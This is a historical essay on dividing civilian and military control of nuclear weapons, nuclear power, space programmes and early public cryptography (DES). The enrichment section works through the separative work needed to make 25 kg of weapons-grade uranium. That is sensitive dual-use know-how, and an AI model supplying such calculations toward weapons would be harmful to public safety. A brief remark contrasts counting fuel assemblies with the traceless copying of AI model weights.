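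In 1948 officers told Truman that storing bombs in Britain would save ten days in an emergency. The Joint Chiefs also wanted to spread the weapons out so that the Soviet Union could not destroy most of them by attacking a few depots, and their commanders planned to use a large share in the first days of a war. Every new base made it harder for a small civilian agency to keep its own staff with the weapons.

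In August 1955 Eisenhower tried to preserve civilian custody where it seemed to matter most, ruling that the AEC would keep any weapon with a yield above 600 kilotons, about 40 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, even at military bases and on ships. Civilian custodians therefore had to live on bases and go to sea. If a commander evacuated his base before the President released the weapons, his bombers could take off with the bombs but not the capsules, and would have to land again before they could attack. Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson added that a civilian on a warship, however well disguised, might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying.

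The AEC solved the problem by appointing the military officers in charge of bases and ships as custodians of the weapons there. Each officer held a set of secret code words. If an authorised commander declared an emergency and sent the matching word, the officer transferred custody of the weapons from the AEC to the Pentagon. Because he acted for both, the transfer might not involve a physical handover. Eisenhower ended this arrangement in 1959 and gave the Pentagon custody of every weapon at its bases.

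### Coded locks

The Joint Committee was by then one of the main defenders of civilian control. In 1954 Congress had required the Pentagon, as well as the AEC, to keep the committee fully informed. In 1958 Congress gave itself sixty days to block any new military atomic agreement with an ally. These powers were of little use if the Pentagon made arrangements without telling the committee.

In late 1960 Representative Chet Holifield led a group from the committee on a tour of NATO bases in Europe. They found American nuclear weapons loaded on allied aircraft and missiles, ready for use at short notice. Some of the aircraft could take off within fifteen minutes. American law barred foreign governments from possessing such weapons, and in 1958 officials had assured Congress that the nuclear parts would stay separate from aircraft and missiles.

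The Pentagon maintained that the weapons were still in American custody, because an American guarded them and nobody could take them without an act of force. Some missiles had two launch keys, one held by an American. The committee did not accept that these safeguards met the law. It also objected that the Pentagon had told the committee about the alert only after putting it into effect. Even the Secretary of Defense had not specifically approved several of the arrangements.

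Holifield's group recommended fitting every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe with a permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming the weapon. In April 1962 President John Kennedy ordered the AEC to develop the locks as quickly as possible for weapons assigned to allied forces. By 1965 the policy also covered weapons for American forces in continental Europe.

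The locks suited newer weapons, which had their fissile material sealed inside. In earlier bombs the material came in a separate capsule, and a custodian could keep a bomb harmless by withholding it. With the sealed designs, a custodian could sometimes hold back another essential part, such as an arming plug, but fitting it to a missile on alert could take too long. A coded lock stayed with the weapon, and a commander could send the code in seconds. The President could therefore let soldiers, even foreign ones, keep a bomb beside an aircraft while withholding the code needed to use it.

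The Joint Committee deserves some of the credit, since its report reached Kennedy in his first weeks in office, when he was looking for ways to tighten control. The Pentagon's custody history concludes that the Defense Department had won the battle for custody but was "soon to lose the war for control of nuclear weapons". That is too strong for the stockpile as a whole, because the Navy had no such locks on its missile submarines during the Cold War and relied on their crews to follow procedure.

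### Controller or supplier?

In February 1961 the AEC again used its remaining custody as leverage. It delayed carrying out Eisenhower's last order to transfer weapons because it worried about sending more to Europe and about the erosion of civilian control. Roswell Gilpatrick, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, denied that moving weapons from the AEC to the Pentagon eroded civilian control at all. He had a point, because the law had required a civilian to head the armed forces since 1947. In May Kennedy let most of the transfers proceed, but he suspended further ones for allied forces and asked for a substantial reserve.

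By 1966 the AEC was due to keep only about 1,800 weapons, some 6 per cent of the stockpile, all of them at military sites. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed handing them over to the military, which would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Lyndon Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967, ending a dispute that had begun over constitutional principle.

The bombs largely remained under civilian control in the broad sense that elected leaders had authority over the armed forces. Wainstein finds that presidents were consistently determined to be the ones who decided whether to use nuclear weapons, and regards the coded locks as evidence of this. Eisenhower personally signed every order for distributing the weapons, with the numbers on a separate paper. Kennedy rejected the Pentagon's whole plan for 1962.

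In 1956, however, Eisenhower authorised in advance the use of nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States, so officers could in some circumstances fire them without asking him. Control also involves deciding where to put weapons and how ready to keep them, which *Guarding the guardians* examines alongside the development of custody policy. Presidents usually approved what the armed forces proposed on these matters, and the alert in Europe shows that the forces could act before they had approval.

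Civilian control in the narrower sense, control by a civilian agency, did weaken as the AEC became mainly a supplier. The Pentagon told it what to make, kept the product and planned how to use it. But the AEC was an unusually powerful supplier, because its laboratories designed the weapons and its plants limited how many the armed forces could have. In the first eight and a half months of fiscal year 1961, it produced only 49 per cent of the weapons scheduled for the year. Even after 1967 it remained responsible for checking the quality of the stockpile and replacing worn-out parts. The armed forces had learned to store and maintain nuclear weapons within a few years, but they still depended on the AEC to design and build them.

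## How were nuclear weapons and nuclear power separated, and did the separation hold?

While Congress was still debating the 1946 Act, which put bombs and reactors under one commission, a State Department board was working out how to separate them. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, headed a committee on the international control of atomic energy. The committee appointed the board's five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, later the AEC's first chairman. The department published their plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, on 28 March 1946.

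The board distrusted any system in which each country ran its own plants and foreign inspectors checked them, because it expected suspicion and deceit. It wanted an international agency to run every dangerous activity and leave the safe ones to governments and companies.

The board considered an activity dangerous if it solved any of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough fissile material of the right quality, and turning that material into a weapon. Dangerous activities therefore included uranium mining, enrichment by any known method, reactors for making plutonium, the plants that extracted it, and research on atomic explosives. A safe activity had to be "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons", whatever its operators intended. Radioactive tracers for medicine easily met this test, as did small research reactors.

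### The hope of spoiling plutonium

Large power stations were a harder case, and the board listed them as safe only if they ran on "denatured" fuel, meaning fissile material mixed with another isotope of the same element that makes it unsuitable for bombs. Chemical treatment cannot separate the two isotopes. For uranium-235, the denaturing isotope is ordinary uranium-238. For plutonium, the obvious candidate was plutonium-240, which forms in any reactor when plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron without splitting. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons. These can start the chain reaction before the bomb has fully compressed its core, so the bomb blows apart early with a smaller explosion.

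The board estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one such power station would need two or three years to turn it into a few bombs. But only about half of all atomic power could come from safe reactors, because dangerous reactors had to make the fuel for them and would generate about as much electricity in the process.

The newspapers claimed more for denaturing than the board had, and General Groves called together a group of Manhattan Project scientists to correct them. Twelve of them, including Oppenheimer and Glenn Seaborg, signed a statement that appears in the Department of State's press notice on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They explained that denaturing would in some cases only weaken a bomb. They estimated that a country would need one to three years to build a plant for removing the denaturing isotope and process enough material for a significant number of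 bombs. But they thought it unwise to count on even one year's delay if the country might already have a secret plant.

A country can use plutonium from ordinary power stations in weapons without removing the plutonium-240, the isotope that can start the chain reaction too early. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium, as the Energy Department later disclosed, though it has never published the exact mix of isotopes. Even if the chain reaction started too early, a bomb of the 1945 design would release roughly as much energy as a thousand tons of TNT, and better designs can avoid the problem.

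The board had partly anticipated this, warning that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed" and that no agency deserved confidence unless it could keep re-examining the line. The United States took a revised version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it, leaving governments to draw the line themselves.

### The arithmetic of enrichment

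Denaturing works better for uranium, because removing the uranium-238 requires an enrichment plant. Most nuclear power stations today run on what the board would have called denatured uranium. How much protection this gives depends on how much more enrichment the fuel would need to become weapons-grade.

Engineers measure that effort in separative work. An enrichment plant takes in a mass *F* of feed and turns it into a mass *P* of enriched product and a mass *W* of depleted leftovers, called tails. If *x* is the share of uranium-235 in each, the work is

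*S* = *P*·*V*(*x*ₚ) + *W*·*V*(*x*_w) − *F*·*V*(*x*_f), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)].

The function *V* is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the material gets closer to pure samples of either one. If masses are in kilograms, the result is in separative work units.

Suppose a country wants 25 kilograms of 90 per cent uranium, enough for a bomb. It starts with natural uranium at 0.711 per cent and leaves 0.3 per cent in the tails. Since all the uranium-235 has to end up in either the product or the tails, the feed must be 25 × (0.9 − 0.003)/(0.00711 − 0.003), or about 5,456 kilograms. That leaves 5,431 kilograms of tails. The values of *V* are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the work is

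25 × 1.758 + 5,431 × 5.771 − 5,456 × 4.869 ≈ 4,820 units.

If the operators stop at 4 per cent, the same feed gives them 606 kilograms of power station fuel. By the same formula, this takes about 3,200 units of separative work, two-thirds of what they would need to enrich that feed to weapons grade.

| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium remaining | Work done so far | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
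| 0.711% (natural) | 5,456 kg | 0 | 0 |
| 4% (power stations) | 606 kg | 3,200 units | 66% |
| 20% | 114 kg | 4,360 units | 90% |
| 90% (weapons) | 25 kg | 4,820 units | 100% |

The percentages are misleading because most of the work of enrichment is removing uranium-238. The plant discards 4,850 kilograms of material, mostly uranium-238, to reach 4 per cent uranium-235, but only another 581 kilograms to go from 4 to 90 per cent.

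A large power station uses about 20 tonnes of 4 per cent fuel a year, which takes some 105,000 units of enrichment work to produce. In principle, a plant with that capacity could instead enrich natural uranium for more than 20 bombs a year, or for about three times as many if it started with power station fuel. The board was therefore right to call enrichment dangerous by any method. A government can promise to stop at 4 per cent, but other countries can rely on that promise only if someone checks how the plant is used.

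### Private reactors, government fuel

The United States began its own separation in 1954, mainly for reasons of foreign policy. According to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), forecasts of electricity demand suggested no immediate need for atomic power. But Britain was making progress, and officials feared that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States too. In 1953 an AEC commissioner, Thomas Murray, warned that countries short of power might drift towards the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race". After the first hydrogen bombs, President Eisenhower also wanted to show that the atom had constructive uses.

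The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies own reactors under licence from the AEC and eased the secrecy rules enough for them to learn how reactors worked. A company first applied for a construction permit, then for a separate licence to load fuel and start operating. This let the AEC approve construction while safety questions were still open.

The fuel remained government property, because the law required the United States to own all such material until Congress dropped the rule in 1964. The AEC lent the fuel to companies, and waived the charge for seven years for those that joined its demonstration programme. For its first ten years, the new industry's private plants therefore ran on government fuel, which came from the same enrichment plants as the uranium for bombs.

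### One agency, three jobs

The 1954 Act kept the AEC in charge of making bombs and also made it responsible for promoting nuclear power and for the safety of the power stations. Its commissioners did not neglect safety, but they were more confident that engineers would solve safety problems than that companies would build reactors without encouragement. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby said the great danger was that unnecessary regulation would kill the industry at birth.

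The first serious test came in January 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more fissile material than it uses. The site was within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported privately that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public.

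Lewis Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman, told a congressional hearing in June that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day Murray revealed the panel's doubts. The AEC refused to give the panel's report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy only if the committee kept it confidential. On 2 August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily have approved a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program".

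The Joint Committee's staff then advised against putting promotion and regulation in separate agencies, because they doubted that an agency which only regulated could recruit enough qualified people. This was a reasonable objection in the 1950s, when few people outside the AEC and its contractors knew much about reactors. In 1957 Congress passed smaller reforms instead, which required public hearings on reactor applications and publication of the safety panel's reports. The AEC disliked them but accepted them because they came in a bill it badly wanted, which provided $500 million of government insurance against reactor accidents.

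By the late 1960s reactors were much larger, and the main worry was that one might lose its cooling water and melt. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested an emergency cooling system on an electrically heated model with a core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the same break that had let out the original coolant. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was far from conclusive. The AEC tried to keep the result quiet, even from the Joint Committee, and rushed out interim rules before its task force had finished studying the problem. It had also been diverting money from this safety research to breeder reactors.

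The public hearings that followed lasted 135 days and exposed disagreements among the AEC's experts. James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, told the industry to stop expecting the AEC to fight its battles and to think of the agency as a referee. By then critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. Walker and Wellock, historians at the successor agency, argue that such attacks obscured how demanding the AEC's regulatory staff had often been. This seems fair, and it strengthens the case for separation, because the public had no good way to tell when the staff had prevailed and when the commissioners had overruled them to help the industry.

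The energy crisis of 1973 and 1974 led the industry's supporters to want a change too, because they hoped a specialised agency would license plants faster. Both sides therefore agreed on separate agencies, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over almost everything else. Both opened on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). About 6,300 of the AEC's employees went to ERDA and 1,970 to the NRC.

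### Why the Pentagon did not get the bomb factories

The 1974 law separated the regulator from the developer, ERDA, which inherited the weapons laboratories and factories along with research on civilian energy. Congress also asked for a study of whether to transfer the weapons work to the Pentagon, which would have divided weapons and civilian energy between military and civilian agencies.

In an appendix to that study, ERDA (1976) explained why the production plants would be hard to divide. None of the plants that made nuclear materials worked only for the military. Three huge enrichment plants, in Tennessee, Kentucky and Ohio, had once operated essentially for weapons, but they stopped producing enriched uranium for bombs in 1964. The three still worked as one system, now mainly for power stations. The Ohio plant also supplied highly enriched uranium for the Navy's reactors, but this work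 took up less than 5 per cent of its effort, and running part of the plant separately for the Navy would have made no economic sense. At Savannah River in South Carolina, reactors built to make weapons material also made plutonium-238 to power spacecraft and heart pacemakers.

ERDA was arguing to keep its own programmes, but the engineering supports its conclusion. The weapons work stayed under civilian control and passed to the new Department of Energy in 1977. Since 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent agency within the department, has run it. The Department of Energy (2025) reports that in recent years more than two-thirds of its budget has gone on the legacy of nuclear weapons, including maintaining the stockpile and cleaning up old sites.

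A legal barrier between power stations and bombs came later still. In 1981 the Energy Department considered extracting plutonium from commercial spent fuel for new weapons. Congress responded with a ban, which became law in January 1983 as part of a bill for the NRC's 1982 and 1983 budgets. The U.S. Code's *Unauthorized dealings in special nuclear material* (2023) forbids anyone, including the government, to use, reprocess or transfer special nuclear material from a licensed power reactor for nuclear explosives. The ban applies only to this material, a legal category that covers plutonium and enriched uranium, and does not mention other military uses, such as fuel for warships.

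### Reactors with two purposes

Most of the world's power reactors are based on a design first used in a submarine. In the early 1950s Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran a joint office of the Navy and the AEC, chose a reactor cooled by pressurised water for USS *Nautilus* because it was compact. His office then adapted the design for Shippingport in Pennsylvania, which began supplying electricity in 1957 as the country's first full-scale nuclear power station. Utilities later bought much larger versions. According to ERDA, the civilian industry also got its zirconium fuel casings and its main method of reprocessing from the weapons programme.

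A reactor breaches the separation if it supplies both a weapons programme and the electricity grid, but not merely because it descends from the same design as a military reactor. Britain's Calder Hall, which Queen Elizabeth II opened in October 1956 as the first industrial-scale nuclear power station, did both. Its engineers called the design PIPPA, for "pressurised pile producing power and plutonium", and in its early years making plutonium for bombs took priority over generating electricity.

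The United States had a similar plant, the N Reactor at Hanford. The AEC built it to make plutonium for weapons and sold its steam to a public utility to generate electricity. By the mid-1970s the reactor was making plutonium for civilian research instead. Its operators could switch between weapons and research plutonium largely by changing how long they left the fuel inside, so inspectors could have learned little about the reactor's purpose from the building itself.

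The Department of Energy's *Interagency Review of the Nonproliferation Implications of Alternative Tritium Production Technologies* (1998) cites the N Reactor and the shared enrichment plants as evidence that the separation "has never been absolute". But it also records that no American commercial reactor had made material for weapons since the mid-1960s, and that with the N Reactor closed, the country had no major nuclear plant serving both civilian and military purposes. The department wrote the review to defend a plan that would create such a plant.

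### Tritium at Watts Bar

Every American nuclear weapon needs tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. When the bomb goes off, a small amount of tritium fuses and releases a burst of neutrons, which makes more of the fissile material split. Tritium decays by about 5.5 per cent a year, so the government has to keep replacing it. The last reactor making it for weapons shut down in 1988. The Department of Energy then recycled tritium from retired weapons, but by the late 1990s it needed a new source.

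The Department of Energy's two main choices for producing tritium were an accelerator, at $3.4 billion to $4.4 billion, and an existing power station, which might need only $613 million in investment. The 1983 ban did not cover tritium, which the law classes as a by-product rather than as special nuclear material because it cannot sustain a chain reaction.

The department chose Watts Bar in Tennessee, a power station owned by Lilienthal's former agency, the Tennessee Valley Authority. Workers put rods containing lithium into the reactor alongside the fuel. When a lithium-6 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it splits into helium and tritium, and the rods hold the tritium until workers remove them and send them to Savannah River for extraction. Physics World's *Proliferation worries grow at US reactor* (1997) reported that the NRC had approved the first four test rods despite protests.

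In its review, the Department of Energy argued that the plan extended an old practice, because the utility belonged to the government and had supplied electricity to the weapons programme for decades. It added that the tritium would be extracted at a military site and that the reactor would stay on the list of plants that international inspectors could visit. Congressman Edward Markey proposed an amendment to close the gap in the law by forbidding commercial reactors to make tritium for weapons. The House passed it, but it did not become law.

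The law supported the department's position, but its argument about precedent was weaker. The United States said it had kept power stations apart from weapons to protect the industry's reputation and to set an example to other countries. Public ownership does little for either purpose, since governments own the power stations in many of the countries the example was meant to influence.

Tritium production began in 2003 and has grown. A second reactor at Watts Bar received its first rods in 2020, and in 2024 the NRC raised the limit for each reactor from 1,792 to 2,496 rods per fuel cycle of about eighteen months, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024). A schedule by Senor lists 1,824 rods for the cycle starting at the first reactor in spring 2026 and 1,920 for the one starting at the second that autumn. NNSA (2026) announced in January a record of 13 extractions in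 nine months.

The separation has held better in the fuel supply. Countries that sell the United States enrichment technology require it to use the resulting uranium only for peaceful purposes. *Interagency Review Needed to Update U.S. Position on Enriched Uranium* (2014), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the department had kept to a rule of using only uranium free of that restriction at Watts Bar, where it produces tritium. The rule became harder to follow in 2013, when the last plant using American technology stopped enriching. The only enrichment plant left in the country, in New Mexico, belonged to the European consortium URENCO, so its uranium could fuel ordinary power reactors but not one producing tritium. Only one of the three agreements the auditors examined mentioned tritium, but the department applied the rule to all three, partly so that other countries would not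 feel free to use imported fuel for military purposes.

### Counting plutonium

The United States could make tritium at a power station because it is one of five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 recognises as nuclear-weapon states. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) apply these safeguards.

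Safeguards resemble an audit. Each plant keeps a record of its nuclear material, and inspectors check whether the books balance over a given period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The IAEA judges the size of a discrepancy against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, compared with about 6 in the Nagasaki bomb. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA uses the same 8 kilograms for plutonium from power stations as for weapons-grade plutonium, and exempts only plutonium that is at least 80 per cent plutonium-238, which gives off a lot of heat. Its inspectors therefore do not rely on the denaturing that the board hoped for in 1946.

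The method works well at power stations, where the fuel comes in large sealed assemblies. Each reactor at Watts Bar holds 193 of them. Inspectors can count the assemblies, put seals on the reactor and monitor the storage pool with cameras. Anyone who removes plutonium has to remove an assembly, which leaves a gap in the count, whereas someone who copies an AI model's weights leaves nothing missing.

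The dangerous activities on the 1946 list remain the hardest to inspect. Reprocessing plants, for example, are difficult to check because operators chop up the fuel and dissolve it in acid. A large plant might handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium. A measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors compensate by taking stock more often and by monitoring pipes and tanks, but they cannot rule out a small diversion by checking the books alone.

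### India's list

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and other countries largely stopped selling India nuclear equipment. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to reopen this trade if India separated its civilian plants from its military ones and let the IAEA inspect the civilian side. India then had to explicitly classify each plant as civilian or military, a separation the United States had made gradually over decades.

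India's Ministry of External Affairs (2006) described separating the country's civilian and military plants as unusually difficult because other nuclear powers had started with a military programme, whereas India's weapons grew out of its research on nuclear power and remained "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme". To classify each plant, the government considered its function, its location and how much its material mattered to national security. It insisted that the decision was India's alone.

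In its plan of March 2006, India promised to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection by 2014. *India's final Nuclear Separation Plan* (Government of India, 2006), which Singh presented to Parliament on 11 May, listed those 14 reactors.

| | Open to inspection | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary power reactors | Tarapur 1–2, Rajasthan 1–6, Kakrapar 1–2, Narora 1–2, Kudankulam 1–2 | Tarapur 3–4, Madras 1–2, Kaiga 1–4 |
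| Breeder reactors | None | Test reactor and prototype at Kalpakkam |
| Research reactors near Mumbai | Apsara, after a move to another site | Dhruva, and Cirus until it closed in 2010 |

The plan opened eight reactors to inspection that would otherwise have stayed closed. It covered 14 in all, which accounted for about 65 per cent of India's nuclear generating capacity, but that share overstates the change. *India's Separation Plan*, published by Outlook India, shows that four of the 14 were already under safeguards. Two more, at Kudankulam, were still under construction, and Russia was supplying them on condition that India accept inspections.

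Critics in the United States cared more about the kind of plant than the number. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that non-proliferation experts thought some plants posed much greater risks than others. Breeder reactors worried them most, because they are well suited to producing weapons plutonium, and India had kept both of its breeders off the civilian list. Critics also pointed out that India was short of uranium, so if it could import fuel for the inspected reactors, it could save its own uranium for the uninspected reactors and for bombs.

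Nicholas Burns, the chief American negotiator, conceded that India would continue its weapons programme and could build new plants to serve it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal*. He replied that most future growth would be civilian, and that India had promised to put future civilian breeders under safeguards. But India would decide which breeders counted as civilian, so the promise gave little assurance about the plants the critics feared most.

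The two sides judged the plan by different standards. Critics wanted it to limit India's weapons, but it could not, because India could still use every plant on the closed list as it wished. Burns could fairly say that inspectors would see more of India's nuclear industry than before. The plan also gave the inspected reactors a clear status, and the IAEA's agreement with India to inspect them came into force on 11 May 2009.

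However, the plan did not even sort India's plants cleanly into civilian and military. The Belfer Center's *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs* argues that it produced three groups: civilian plants under safeguards, civilian plants outside them, and military plants. Reactors in the second group, such as those at Kaiga, supply electricity to the public, but nobody outside India can check where their plutonium goes. The overlap that the plan was supposed to end therefore continues in that group.

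Japan has no military nuclear programme to separate from its civilian one, because its Atomic Energy Basic Law of 1955 restricts all nuclear research, development and use to peaceful purposes. The IAEA inspects everything. The technology could still serve a weapons programme. Japan has its own enrichment plant and owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. That is about 5,500 times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA defines as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb.

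## How did the same split work for space and for cryptography?

The United States also divided space and cryptography between civilian and military agencies, but neither field has a material like plutonium for inspectors to count. A rocket can carry a telescope or a spy camera, and one cipher can protect both a bank and an army, so Congress had to assign the work by purpose.

### The rule in the Space Act

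Before 1958 the armed forces ran the American space effort, and even its civilian parts served military ends. In 1955 a panel of President Eisenhower's advisers hoped eventually to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit, but no law settled where a country's airspace ended. According to Day's *Invitation to Struggle*, the panel proposed launching a small scientific satellite first to set a precedent for spy satellites. The government chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket to launch it, partly because the Army's candidate was too obviously a missile. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) contributed $2.5 million to the cost.

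After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, Eisenhower at first wanted to keep all space work in the Pentagon to avoid duplication. His science adviser, James Killian, doubted that the military would look after the interests of civilian scientists. Vice President Richard Nixon argued that a separate civilian programme would do more for the country's position in the world. Eisenhower changed his mind and proposed a new agency built on the government's civilian aircraft research body, which became the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA).

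The *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* made NASA, a civilian agency, responsible for all government space activities except those "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons, military operations or national defence. The Pentagon got those, along with the research they needed, and the President decided which agency was responsible for any given activity. Day calls the line "purposely blurry", but work without a mainly military purpose belonged to NASA by default. Unlike the AEC, NASA had no monopoly, and the armed forces could keep building their own rockets and satellites.

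Eisenhower gave human spaceflight to NASA in August 1958. Over the next two years NASA also took over the Army's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and Wernher von Braun's rocket team in Alabama, along with thousands of staff. The Air Force spent the following decade looking for a military reason to put officers in orbit. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara cancelled the Air Force's space plane in 1963, and the Nixon administration cancelled its crewed laboratory in 1969. Satellites without crews could do much of the proposed work more cheaply.

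NASA could also refuse the Pentagon, because it had its own engineers, its own money and a task set by President Kennedy. In late 1962 McNamara proposed merging Gemini, NASA's programme for two-man spaceflight, with the Air Force's effort and putting both under the Pentagon. NASA's administrator, James Webb, replied that Gemini was vital to the Moon landing Kennedy had ordered. McNamara settled for a joint planning board, which changed little.

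### A committee that nobody told

Congress adapted the atomic law's Military Liaison Committee for space and made it more balanced. NASA and the Pentagon had equal numbers of members on the new Civilian-Military Liaison Committee, and the two agencies had to keep each other fully informed. The Space Act also let NASA's administrator take disputes to the President, whereas the atomic law had given that right only to the military side.

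The arrangement failed almost at once. In December 1958 Air Force officers met NASA officials to compare plans for upper stages, the rocket stages that carry satellites the last stretch into orbit. The officers did not mention Agena B, which they were considering for spy satellites, so NASA did not know it had any reason to use its right of appeal. The following spring NASA signed contracts for a similar stage called Vega. It learned about Agena B gradually and cancelled Vega in December 1959. The duplication had cost $16 million, and Congress's auditors mostly blamed the Air Force.

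In September 1960 the civilian and military sides set up a coordinating board in place of the old committee. The committee formally existed until a reorganisation in 1965, according to the US Code's *Secs. 2474 to 2477* (2021).

### The secret programme beside the public one

In February 1958, a month before he decided to create a civilian space agency, Eisenhower approved a secret satellite that would photograph the Soviet Union and drop the film back to Earth in a capsule. He put the CIA in charge of the project, later called CORONA. The CIA is a civilian agency, so in the narrow sense even spying from orbit was partly under civilian control.

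The government announced the CORONA launches as DISCOVERER, a research series. The Eisenhower Foundation's *U.S. Officials Evaluate Secrecy and Cover Stories for Project CORONA Reconnaissance Satellites* summarises a top-secret report of March 1959 on how long this cover story could last. The report predicted that technical experts would work out that DISCOVERER had something to do with reconnaissance. It suggested admitting that DISCOVERER helped SENTRY, a reconnaissance satellite the public already knew about, while hiding that CORONA would itself take pictures. CORONA had flown more than 100 missions by the late 1960s. A separate organisation, the National Reconnaissance Office, had by then taken charge of spy satellites, so the country had three space programmes.

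NASA's links with the other two were closer than the public knew, as *NASA's Secret Relationships* (David, 2015) shows from declassified documents. NASA officials helped maintain the story that the CIA's U-2 spy plane was studying the weather, and were embarrassed when the Soviet Union shot one down in 1960. The camera on NASA's Lunar Orbiters, which photographed landing sites for the Apollo astronauts, came from a cancelled spy satellite. In August 1965 NASA agreed that its own cameras in Earth orbit would show no detail smaller than about 20 metres, and that the reconnaissance office would review its plans.

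NASA did not always give way. In 1975 it was about to launch a satellite to measure the height of the sea surface, and the Pentagon feared that the Soviet Union could use the data to aim submarine missiles. NASA refused to encrypt the data but agreed to limit access to measurements from areas where Soviet submarines operated. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter ordered the release of all the data, after new civilian leaders at the Pentagon concluded that the Soviet Union would gain nothing from it.

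### Shared rockets and satellites

The civilian and military space programmes also continued to share some rockets. Air Force launchers began as refurbished ballistic missiles and carried satellites for the Pentagon, the reconnaissance office and NASA, according to Air University Press' *Assured Access* (2021). But in the 1960s NASA built the larger Saturn rockets for its Moon programme while the Air Force developed the Titan. Day regards these parallel programmes as duplication that Eisenhower never intended.

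The Space Shuttle was the main attempt to end the split. NASA needed the Pentagon's support to get funding, so it accepted the Air Force's design. NASA had proposed a cargo bay of 14 by 45 feet, but the Air Force insisted on 15 by 60 because 71 of the 149 military payloads it expected to launch in the 1980s would not fit in the smaller one. The Air Force also wanted the Shuttle to be able to glide 1,100 miles to either side of its path, which required larger wings. That range would let a Shuttle launched from California with a secret satellite return there after a single orbit instead of coming down in the Soviet Union.

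In 1981 President Ronald Reagan ordered all government payloads onto the Shuttle, over the objections of Air Force officers. Duplicate launch systems had cost money, but they had also provided a backup if one failed. The reconnaissance office and the Air Force redesigned some satellites so that only the Shuttle could launch them. When *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, those satellites had to wait on the ground. Other rockets failed around the same time, and for several years the country had only one reconnaissance satellite in orbit.

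The Global Positioning System (GPS) stayed under military control but came to serve civilians as well. The Air Force launched the first satellite in 1978. After Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course in 1983, President Ronald Reagan promised civilians free use of the system. The satellites broadcast an open signal and an encrypted one for the armed forces. At first the Pentagon deliberately degraded the open signal to an accuracy of about 100 metres. President Bill Clinton ended this in May 2000, when aircraft, ships and telephone companies already depended on GPS. The Transportation Department now sets policy jointly with the Pentagon, but military crews still operate the satellites.

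Dividing space work by purpose therefore gave the country an open scientific programme that the military did not run. But civilian and military work still shared technology, and secret agencies kept some control over what the open programme could photograph and publish.

### The NSA and the first public cipher

In cryptography, the military side, the NSA, began with nearly all the knowledge. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson 1998), an internal NSA history, explains that only governments had been able to afford serious work on codes. By 1979, when a panel reviewed the NSA's code-breaking, public researchers were producing methods that only specialists had once had.

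Businesses and civilian agencies had started to need encryption for their computers. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency now called NIST, requested proposals for a public cipher. IBM supplied the design that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. DES scrambles data in 16 rounds under a secret key and relies on eight lookup tables called S-boxes. The bureau had few cryptographers, so it asked the NSA to evaluate the design.

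Two features of DES made outsiders suspicious. Its keys had 56 bits (binary digits), while an earlier IBM cipher had used keys of up to 128. Critics thought the NSA could build a machine to try all 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. Also, nobody would explain how the designers had chosen the numbers in the S-boxes, and those numbers might have concealed a weakness known only to the NSA.

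According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a Senate committee investigated in 1978 and found that the NSA had persuaded IBM that the shorter key was enough and had helped indirectly with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design.

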